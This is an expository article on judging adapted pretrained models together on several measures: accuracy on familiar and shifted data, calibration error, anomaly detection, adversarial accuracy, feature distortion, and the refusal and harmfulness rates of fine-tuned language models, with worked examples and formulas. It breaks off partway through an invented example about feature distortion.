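# Evaluating safety and generalisation together when pretrained models are adapted

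## Adapting a pretrained model, and why accuracy is not enough to judge the result

A pretrained model is a neural network that has already been trained on a large, general body of data, such as millions of photographs or a large collection of text. A hospital that wants to sort X-rays, or a company that wants a customer-service assistant, usually adapts a pretrained model with a much smaller set of its own examples instead of training a network from scratch. The adaptation protocol specifies which parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, also called weights) change, in what order, on what data and with what training signal.

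Starting from a pretrained model usually helps. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of ResNet-50, a standard image network. Pretraining on unlabelled photographs from the ImageNet collection raises its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, from 94% to 98%. But a pretrained ResNet-50 that scores 98% on CIFAR-10 after adaptation scores only 82% on STL, a different collection of pictures with largely the same classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that drop, whether the network's confidence matches how often it is right, or what happens when a picture belongs to none of the ten classes. For a language model, how it answers harmful requests also matters. Adaptation can change all of these, so some researchers now measure them together on the same adapted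 model.

### What each protocol changes

An image classifier has two parts. Most of the network is a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. The last layer, the head, turns those features into a score for each class. Kumar and colleagues write this as $f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$, where $B$ stands for the extractor's parameters and $v$ for the head.

Linear probing (LP) trains only a new head and keeps $B$ frozen at its pretrained values. This takes little compute and preserves the pretrained features, but it also prevents them from adapting to the task.

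Full fine-tuning (FT) updates both the extractor $B$ and the head $v$. The extractor starts from its pretrained values, but the head usually starts from random ones, so the early changes to the extractor are responses to the errors of an untrained head. Kumar and colleagues attribute many of the problems with full fine-tuning to this.

LP+FT starts with linear probing, then fine-tunes the full model from the trained head. Practitioners had used it as a rule of thumb for some years before Kumar and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for it and reported better average accuracy than with either protocol alone.

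Full fine-tuning is expensive for large language models because each task needs its own copy of billions of parameters. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) adds to a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices (this $B$ is not the extractor above). If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while a correction of rank two, which Hu and colleagues found could be enough, holds about 49,000. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$, so the adapted model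 runs as fast as a fully fine-tuned one.

IA3, introduced in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), trains even fewer parameters. It adds three trainable vectors to each block of the network to rescale the keys and values of the attention layer and the hidden values of the feed-forward layer. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) puts the trained share at about 0.02% for T0-3B, a model with three billion parameters.

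Prompt tuning leaves the network itself unchanged. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained a "soft prompt", a sequence of vectors placed before the input's word embeddings. These vectors need not correspond to real words. P-Tuning is a similar method, which Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *PEFT-Bench*, implement with 100 such vectors and a small auxiliary network that produces them.

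LoRA is by far the most common of these methods. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, collected 49,982 usable PEFT configuration files from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. LoRA accounted for 48,007 of them, prompt tuning for 640 and IA3 for 100. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classes LoRA as the standard, prompt tuning as niche and IA3 as deprecated. A safety finding about LoRA is therefore relevant to many more models in circulation than a finding about IA3.

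### Data from the same source, and data from elsewhere

Test data is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same source as the adaptation data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it poses the same task but comes from a different source. The expected loss of the model $f$ is $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)]$ in both cases, but the inputs $x$ and correct labels $y$ come from different distributions.

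"A different source" can mean that the style or origin of the data changes while the classes stay the same. DomainNet, a collection that several later studies use, contains sketches, clip art, paintings and photographs of the same kinds of object, so a researcher can adapt a model to the sketches and test it on the paintings. It can also mean a subpopulation shift, in which the make-up of each class changes but the style may not. For example, the test photographs labelled "dog" might show breeds that were missing from training. In both cases, a correct answer exists and the model should give it.

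A model should flag an input that belongs to none of its known classes, because any label it assigns will be wrong. For example, a classifier of ten kinds of object may receive a picture of a brick wall, or pure noise. Many papers call this task OOD detection, but "anomaly detection" is clearer because it is harder to confuse with OOD accuracy. Whether an input is an anomaly or a distribution shift depends on the labels the model must choose from. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives an unseen dog breed as an example of something to detect, for a model trained on other breeds. That is right if the model's task is to name the breed, but if its task is only to tell dogs from cats, the same photograph is a subpopulation shift and the model should answer "dog".

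A model that gives steady answers however odd the input looks may be worse at signalling that the input is odd. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) suggests this and cites earlier work in support.

Blurring an image or adding noise or fog also leaves its correct label unchanged, so accuracy on such images is a form of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. But studies of adaptation tend to treat it as a measure of safety, seemingly more by convention than on principle.

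### Two meanings of "safety"

The filing goes back to a research agenda. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided the field into four areas:

- robustness, or withstanding adversaries and unusual events;
- monitoring, or detecting misuse and knowing when to trust a prediction;
- alignment, or building models whose objectives match human values;
- systemic safety, or reducing the risks in how people handle these systems, cyberattacks included.

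Robustness includes resistance to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to cause errors. Monitoring includes anomaly detection, because an operator needs a warning when an unfamiliar input arrives. It also includes calibration, because the operator can't easily tell when to overrule a model if predictions it makes with 70% confidence aren't right about 70% of the time.

*PixMix* turned part of this agenda into scores for image classifiers: accuracy on corrupted images, consistency of predictions across slightly changed images, resistance to adversarial inputs, calibration and anomaly detection. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) applied all of these except consistency to adapted models. Those four are the classifier safety metrics. None of them measures alignment, which is probably the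 part of the agenda closest to what most people now mean by AI safety.

Work on language models uses the word "safety" differently, usually to mean how a model responds when a user asks for something harmful, whether it refuses, complies or gives a dangerous answer. Taraghi and colleagues sort such requests into eleven hazard categories, including child abuse and adult content, and measure how the answers change after fine-tuning on harmless data. Models learn to refuse largely through deliberate training, and they differ in their safeguards before fine-tuning. Meta put its Llama 3 model through two stages of safety tuning, while Mistral's 7B Instruct model has no moderation mechanism, according to its documentation.

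Neither usage is a mistake. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found eight broad types of risk under the heading of AI safety, with noise and outliers the most frequent. The search ended in November 2023, so the literature may well have moved towards language models since.

But results under one meaning of safety do not automatically carry over to the other. A network that grades tumours can be badly overconfident, but it receives no harmful requests to refuse. A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect refusal score however poorly calibrated it was. Finding that LP+FT improves calibration in an image classifier would therefore be no evidence that it preserves refusals in a language model, or vice versa, and each effect would have to be tested separately.

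### Why measure everything on the same model

A model's accuracy, calibration and other properties should be assessed together because they all depend on the same weights. Adapting the weights to improve accuracy can change the other properties too. A hospital that deploys the adapted model gets both its accuracy and its calibration, and cannot take one of them from a different model.

However, developers mostly choose a protocol, its settings and the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one point in training) based only on performance on held-out ID data. Belanec and colleagues, for instance, check the loss on held-out data after every 5% of training and keep the checkpoint where it is lowest. This is sensible, and a classifier's usual loss does penalise misplaced confidence on familiar data to some extent, but it does not account for anomalies, attacks or shifted data. In some fields,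 researchers do not measure these other properties at all. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reviewed 152 papers on pretrained models for satellite and aerial imagery and found none that reported a calibration metric.

It is hard to fill the gaps by combining studies, taking accuracy from one and calibration from another. Studies rarely use the same checkpoints, learning rates and data processing, even when their protocols share a name, so the combined results may not describe any model that has been trained. An earlier audit of those 152 papers, which Lehmann and colleagues cite, found 46 cases in which reported accuracies for the same model and benchmark differed by more than ten points. Belanec and colleagues report that missing code makes baselines hard to reproduce in PEFT research, and that some papers copy earlier results without rerunning the experiments.

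It can also hide losses. The *PixMix* experiments on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with a hundred classes, make the point well because they score every method on every metric:

| Training method | Error on corrupted images (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Anomaly detection (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.0 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
| Mixup | 48.0 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 51.5 | 15.2 | 90.3 |
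| PixMix | 30.5 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, cuts calibration error by more than half but makes anomaly detection worse. It would look like a clear success in a paper that measured only calibration. Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain on a set of known outliers, is best at anomaly detection but slightly worse than the baseline on corrupted images. PixMix, which mixes fractals and similar pictures into the training images, improves on the baseline on every measure, so these trade-offs are not inevitable. However, these methods alter the training images and are not adaptation protocols, so the results show that such losses happen but not that the choice between linear probing (LP) and fine-tuning (FT) causes them.

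In *Exploring the Design of Adaptation Protocols for Improved Generalization* (2022), Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan worried that new adaptation protocols aim to improve one aspect of generalisation, possibly at the expense of others. In their 2023 paper, they found that no protocol performed best on every metric.

Two models can also perform similarly on familiar data but differently when conditions change. Lehmann and colleagues put linear probes on 16 frozen feature extractors, some pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery and some on ordinary photographs. On the two datasets where every extractor received the same colour images, the groups had nearly identical average calibration errors, 0.023 and 0.024. Under heavy simulated cloud, the errors rose to 0.44 for the satellite group and 0.25 for the others. Because the study kept the protocol fixed while varying the extractor, and used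 synthetic clouds, it supports the general case for wider testing more than any claim about how to adapt a model.

### The case for separate tests

One advantage of testing a single property at a time is that it takes less computation. Taraghi and colleagues evaluated 235 fine-tuned conversational models for both safety and fairness, and limited computing resources kept them to models of seven or eight billion parameters. A narrower study could have used the same resources to test larger models or more tasks. How much computation is saved depends on the metric, however. Measuring in-distribution calibration adds almost none, since it needs only the confidences that an accuracy test already produces, whereas an adversarial test has to construct an attack for each image in several steps.

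Narrow studies are also better at isolating causes. Kumar and colleagues could prove why full fine-tuning can fail on OOD data because they considered only prediction error in a simplified linear network. A comparable proof covering calibration, anomalies and attacks at once is hard to imagine. A broad evaluation can reveal that a protocol did worse on something without showing why. But this is a reason to do both kinds of study, and it doesn't help someone who has to pick a model to deploy.

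The more serious objection to joint testing is that it may be unnecessary. If accuracy, calibration and the other measures improve and worsen together, a good score on one mostly predicts good scores on the others. The *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* survey describes a study that gives this objection some support. In that study, fine-tuning language models on in-distribution data could improve their detection of out-of-distribution inputs, so training for a task can also improve a safety property.

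The evidence on whether the properties are correlated is mixed. Lehmann and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Minderer and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues, which found that accuracy and calibration are correlated mainly among high-performing models and that the relationship does not generalise across datasets. A developer who wants to use accuracy as a proxy for calibration would therefore need to check the correlation on models and data like their own, which requires measuring both.

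## The metrics and how each is calculated

Most of the classifier tests below come from the PixMix suite of Hendrycks and colleagues, which Trivedi and colleagues later applied to adapted models. The PixMix tables mostly report error rates, where lower is better. Trivedi and colleagues report accuracies, and they report calibration as one minus the calibration error, so higher is always better in their tables. Some studies also combine the scores into a single number, such as an average rank or the QUBA score.

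### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

ID accuracy is the share of held-out examples, from the same source as the adaptation data, that the model labels correctly:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of test examples, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted label and $y_i$ is the true one. The term inside the sum equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. A perfect model scores 100%, and random guessing among ten equally common classes scores 10%. If the classes aren't equally common, a useless model can score well. For example, always answering "healthy" scores 90% when 90% of scans are healthy. Small differences in score may also be due to chance. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a score of 95% has a sampling error of roughly 0.4 points either way, and variation between training runs adds to this.

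OOD accuracy is calculated the same way, but on test data from a different source. It depends heavily on which source the researchers choose, and a low score may mean that the new images are hard, not that the model is fragile. The test data may also differ from the adaptation data but resemble the pretraining data. Trivedi and colleagues point out that Living17, one of their three test beds, is a subset of ImageNet, and that the feature extractor they used for it was pretrained on ImageNet. A protocol that leaves the pretrained features unchanged has an advantage on Living17 that it might not have on data absent from pretraining.

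### Effective robustness

Models that do better on familiar data tend to do better on unfamiliar data too, so a high OOD accuracy may just reflect a high ID accuracy. Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers take many models trained from scratch on the task, plot the OOD accuracy of each against its ID accuracy, and fit a line. The effective robustness of an adapted model is its height above that line:

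$$\text{ER} = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} - \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b\big)$$

Researchers fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$ after applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to each accuracy, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They use this scale, known as the probit scale, because it makes the relationship closer to a straight line. A model that scores 66% where the line predicts 60% has an effective robustness of six percentage points. An effective robustness of zero means that the model is about as robust as the line predicts from its ID accuracy.

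*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) fitted lines to 78 ImageNet models trained from scratch, then tested 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some pretrained models were well above the line on ImageNet Sketch, which contains sketches of the same classes. On ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles the original photographs, the best was only 1.80 points above it.

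Their explanation is that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike the task data but doesn't correct biases in that data. They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, when the task data varies only within a subspace $W_{\text{ref}}$ of all possible inputs. Training then ends at the weights

$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

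The first term depends only on the task data. The second is the part of the starting weights that lies in directions the task data never covers. Pretraining changes only the second term, so it can only affect predictions on inputs with a component in those directions. Experiments with tinted photographs showed the same pattern in real networks. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness when the tint was correlated with the label in training but not at test time, and a substantial amount when the test images had a tint absent from training.

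The metric only makes sense when the baseline models lie close to the line, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose shifts where they do. It also takes a lot of computation, because the baselines have to be trained. For the tinted photographs, the team reduced this by fitting the line to one model at different points in its training. A model with poor ID accuracy can be far above the line and still have lower OOD accuracy than a baseline with high ID accuracy, so anyone choosing a model to deploy would also want the raw OOD accuracy.

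### Accuracy on corrupted images

Mean corruption accuracy starts from the ID test set. A program damages each image in 15 ways, such as fog, snow and motion blur, at five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered copies. The score is the average accuracy over all of them:

$$\text{mCA} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{acc}_{c,s}$$

where $\text{acc}_{c,s}$ is the accuracy on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. There is no fixed threshold for a good value. The useful comparison is with the same model's accuracy on the undamaged images, since a model that starts higher will usually end higher.

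An average over 75 conditions can hide large differences between them. On ImageNet, PixMix lowered the average corruption-error score from 78.2 to 65.8. The score fell from 78 to 53 for Gaussian noise but only from 90 to 88 for glass blur, so the average would tell a developer whose cameras look through dirty glass very little.

Another problem is that a model may have trained on images very similar to the test corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues compare methods that train on noisy images separately because that noise can nearly overlap with the test corruptions. In a related test of whether predictions stay stable as an image changes, two such methods scored well mostly because of the noise categories. Trivedi and colleagues add a second set of ten corruptions, chosen to look different from the first 15, so this kind of overlap is less likely to decide the result.

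### Calibration error

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence in its answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the confidence. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. A real test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence. In each bin they compare the accuracy, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

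$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The PixMix suite uses root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error instead, which squares the gaps before averaging them:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\big[(\mathbb{P}(Y=\hat{Y}\mid C=c)-c)^2\big]} \approx \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big)^2}$$

Here $C$ is again the confidence. Both errors are zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never below the ECE when both use the same bins.

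Take ten predictions in two confidence groups, with invented numbers:

| Group | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 5 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 (too confident) |
| Low confidence | 5 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 (not confident enough) |

Each group holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.20$. The RMS error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.09 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = \sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22, which Trivedi and colleagues would report as 0.78.

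If all ten predictions go in a single bin instead, the average confidence is 0.70 and the accuracy is 0.60, so both errors drop to 0.10, although the model hasn't changed. The overconfidence in one group and the underconfidence in the other partly cancel each other, a weakness of binning that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes. Using more bins reduces the cancelling but leaves fewer predictions in each, which makes the estimate noisier. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also notes that a tiny change in one prediction's confidence can move it into the next bin and make the score jump.

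*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) reports that bins with equal numbers of predictions give less biased estimates than bins of equal width, and the PixMix suite uses adaptive bins, which are set from the data. But *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reports that no estimator can guarantee an accurate value of the squared calibration error from a finite sample without extra assumptions. A gap of a few thousandths between two protocols therefore means little, particularly if the studies used different bins. Resampling the test set many times with replacement and recalculating the error each time shows how much it varies.

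Calibration error also depends on the test images. The PixMix baseline on CIFAR-100 has an RMS calibration error of 14.6% on clean images and 31.2% on corrupted ones. Trivedi and colleagues therefore report calibration separately for ID data, OOD data and each set of corruptions.

Low calibration error doesn't mean the confidences are useful. Suppose two classes are equally common and a model always gives 50% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, penalises this model and needs no bins, but it mixes accuracy with calibration. The 2025 review recommends reporting the square root of the Brier score next to a binned metric when the test set is small.

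Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that accuracy can improve during training while calibration worsens, as happened when a 110-layer network's test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% late in training. They concluded that modern networks were poorly calibrated, but the 2025 review cites later evidence that newer models, especially those without convolutions (the sliding filters of older image networks), are among the best calibrated.

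Some miscalibration is also easy to fix with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. The developer chooses this number using held-out data. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends it when comparing models, because overall over- or underconfidence can mask other differences between them. If one protocol looks worse than another only before temperature scaling, the difference may not matter much in practice. But Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution, so the fix may not work on OOD data.

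### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector gives each input a score, with higher scores for inputs that look more unusual. The simplest score is the negative of the classifier's highest class probability, $-\max_c f_c(x)$. This score is highest when the classifier is least confident, and it requires no extra training. The tester mixes ordinary test images with anomalies and measures how well the score separates them.

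The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, as the threshold for raising an alarm varies. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

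Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier's highest class probabilities are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 for three normal inputs, and 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40 for three anomalies. There are nine ways to pair an anomaly with a normal input, and a pair is correct when the anomaly has the lower confidence. The anomalies at 0.50 and 0.40 are below all three normal inputs, which gives six correct pairs. The anomaly at 0.70 is below 0.95 and 0.80 but above 0.60, which gives two more. The AUROC is therefore $8/9$, or about 89%.

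Catching all three anomalies requires flagging every input with a confidence of 0.70 or less. That includes one of the three normal inputs, so the false alarm rate would be one third.

Real detectors can also have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) used a CIFAR-10 classifier's highest class probability to detect anomalies and got an AUROC of 89.3%. At the threshold that caught 95% of anomalies, 34.9% of normal images raised a false alarm. If one input in a hundred were anomalous, there would be about 36 false alarms for every anomaly caught. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, so the paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which does. For the same detector, this area was 59.2% in a test with one anomaly for every five normal images.

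The choice of anomalies matters at least as much. The PixMix suite averages over seven sets:

- Gaussian noise
- Rademacher noise, in which every pixel takes one of two extreme values
- computer-generated blobs
- textures
- photographs of house numbers
- photographs from a collection called LSUN
- Places69, photographs of 69 types of scene

Noise and blobs make up three of the seven, and they can be very easy to spot. Hendrycks and colleagues ran a similar test on a network that classifies scenes into 365 types. After fine-tuning with PixMix, its average AUROC was 87.6%. It scored 100% on both kinds of noise and on the blobs, but only 62.3% on Places69, which contains scenes outside those 365 types. Such scenes are probably closer to the anomalies the network would meet in use. Without PixMix, the same network scored 41.9% on blobs, which is below chance and means it tended to assign higher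 confidence to blobs than to real scenes.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration. A classifier that is far too confident about everything can still score 100% if it is slightly less confident about anomalies.

### Accuracy under attack

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them to cause errors. The suite uses projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction increases the model's loss:

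$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\,\ell$ shows how the loss changes with each pixel, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a step moves any pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 2/255 and take 20 steps. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so no pixel changes by more than two levels, which a person would be unlikely to notice. Trivedi and colleagues take ten steps and print the limit as 2/225, probably a misprint for 2/255.

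Ordinary networks do very badly on this test. The PixMix baseline classifies 8.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and PixMix classifies 17.9% correctly. On ImageNet, every method the team tested scored zero, so the test couldn't be used to compare them. Differences near zero are hard to interpret, because a model that resists 2% of attacks is not much safer in practice than one that resists none.

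The score is also only an upper limit on how robust the model is to changes of that size, because more steps or a different method might find a damaging change that the attack missed. Scores from studies with different limits or numbers of steps aren't comparable. High adversarial accuracy can also come with lower accuracy on clean images. In the PixMix paper, training an ImageNet network on attacked images raised its error on clean images from 23.9% to 45.5%.

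### How far the features moved

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares a network's features before and after adaptation. The researcher runs the same images through both versions of the network and records the features in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image. After subtracting each column's mean, the common linear form of CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

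where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, it measures whether the two versions treat the same pairs of images as similar. The result is 1 if the pattern of similarities is unchanged and approaches 0 as the patterns become unrelated. Rotating all the features, or scaling them by the same factor, makes no difference.

Trivedi and colleagues calculate CKA in batches and treat values above about 0.9 as low distortion. They prefer CKA to the straight-line distance between old and new features, which Kumar and colleagues used, but say other similarity measures would also work.

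CKA can help explain the other results but can't replace them, because it isn't a safety score and a higher value isn't necessarily better. Linear probing never changes the feature extractor, so it always scores exactly 1, even if the new head is badly calibrated. A low value could mean that fine-tuning damaged useful features or that the model learned features the task needed.

### Scoring what a language model writes

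A language model's answer to a harmful request has to be interpreted, unlike a classifier's answer, which is either right or wrong. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so another model judges them. This may be a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text or a general language model that follows written grading instructions.

The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that a judge labels harmful. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) gave each model 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks. Their judge was Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta.

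The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. If the judge makes a yes-or-no decision, the refusal rate is 100% minus the compliance rate. To judge compliance, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the judge that comes with SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 requests in 44 risk categories. The judge is a Mistral model that the benchmark's developers fine-tuned on 2,640 requests and answers labelled by hand.

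Harmfulness should be low and refusal of harmful requests high, but an answer can be harmless without being a plain refusal. For example, if someone asks how to make a weapon, the model might explain the legal and physical dangers without giving any usable instructions. A study that accepts only refusals as safe would mark this answer as unsafe.

Both rates depend on the list of requests. For one part of their list, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out requests with clearly harmful intent. When they checked 100 of its classifications by hand, they agreed with 78%, so some of the requests labelled harmful are probably open to dispute. The rates also depend on the judge. If it wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe model will appear to have a harmfulness rate of 3%. The paper also cites Fraser and colleagues, who found that changing the temperature, which controls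 how random the model's answers are, can substantially alter safety results. (Temperature scaling in classifiers is unrelated.) A rate is therefore most informative when compared with the rate for the same model before fine-tuning, measured with the same requests, settings and judge.

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal rate, so researchers also need to measure the share of harmless requests that a model declines, which should be close to zero. The XSTest benchmark measures this with 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program, and includes 200 unsafe requests for contrast. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe requests, so they could measure whether fine-tuning made a model answer more harmful requests, but not whether it made the model refuse more harmless ones.

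Finally, an answer may be neither a refusal nor harmful but just nonsense, and judges can mistake nonsense for harm. Perplexity helps to catch this. A separate language model reads the answer and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the ones before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $w_i$ is the $i$-th. If the reading model gave every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower values mean more predictable text, which is usually more coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues use GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as the reader. Perplexity is only a rough check, since repetitive text can score very well, and a correct answer full of unusual technical terms can score badly. A sudden rise after fine-tuning is a good reason to read some of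 the answers before trusting the judge's verdict on them.

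## Linear probing before fine-tuning, judged on accuracy

Before 2022, researchers mostly compared linear probing (LP) and full fine-tuning (FT) on in-distribution data, where fine-tuning was usually more accurate. They tended to fine-tune the whole network even when they cared about out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and used linear probing mainly to study what a network's features contained. Kumar and colleagues then showed that fine-tuning could be less accurate than linear probing on OOD data, and that linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP+FT) often avoided this drop in accuracy. After this, researchers began to study the choice of adaptation protocol itself.

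### Ten distribution shifts

The team adapted networks to six datasets and tested them on ten shifts. Networks adapted to ImageNet were tested on newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2), sketches, artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify (ImageNet-A). Those adapted to CIFAR-10 were tested on STL and on CIFAR-10.1, a close replication of CIFAR-10. Those adapted to DomainNet's sketches were tested on its other styles, and those adapted to satellite images of North America were tested on images of Africa and Europe. The last two shifts, Living-17 and Entity-30, are subpopulation shifts. In Living-17, for example, a network learns the class "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and is tested on brown bears and polar bears.

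For each protocol, the team picked the learning rate by accuracy on held-out in-distribution (ID) data and used the OOD data only for the final scores. They ran most configurations three times, but the ImageNet ones only once. The average accuracies were:

| Protocol | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LP | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| FT | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| LP+FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning was about two points better than linear probing on ID data and seven points worse on OOD data. LP+FT beat fine-tuning by about one point on ID data and ten on OOD data, for a similar amount of computation.

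The seven-point gap is an average, though, and a poor guide to the loss on any particular shift. Fine-tuning was about 18 to 24 points behind linear probing on DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Over the other seven shifts, it trailed by an average of only a little over one point, partly because it beat linear probing by almost ten points on CIFAR-10.1.

LP+FT wasn't always the best on OOD data either. On Entity-30 it scored 62.3% against 63.2% for linear probing, a difference within the margin of error. When the team repeated Living-17 with two networks from CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, linear probing beat LP+FT by about 1.5 points. LP+FT still beat fine-tuning by roughly five points with one network and ten with the other.

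Better ID accuracy doesn't fully explain LP+FT's advantage over fine-tuning. When CIFAR-10 checkpoints from both protocols were matched at 97.2% accuracy on ID data, LP+FT scored 90.2% on STL and fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the OOD loss with a model in which the extractor $B$ and the head $v$ are each a single linear layer: $f(x) = v^\top B x$. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the correct outputs, the squared training loss has this gradient with respect to the extractor:

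$$\nabla_B \hat{L} = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

The bracket contains the model's errors on the training data. A random head makes large errors, so early training can change the extractor a lot even if the pretrained features were already good.

The $X$ at the end of the gradient restricts where those changes can happen. Let $u$ be a direction at right angles to every training input, so that $Xu = 0$. Multiplying the gradient by $u$ gives zero, so fine-tuning never changes $Bu$, the features the model computes for $u$. Fine-tuning therefore causes feature distortion, in which features change in the directions that the training data covers but stay the same in directions at right angles to them.

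A small invented example shows why it matters. Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the correct output is $3.5x_1 + 3.5x_2$. The pretrained extractor computes one feature, $x_1 + x_2$, so $B = (1, 1)$, and a head of 3.5 would make the model correct on every input. But the only training input is $(1, 0)$, with the correct output 3.5.

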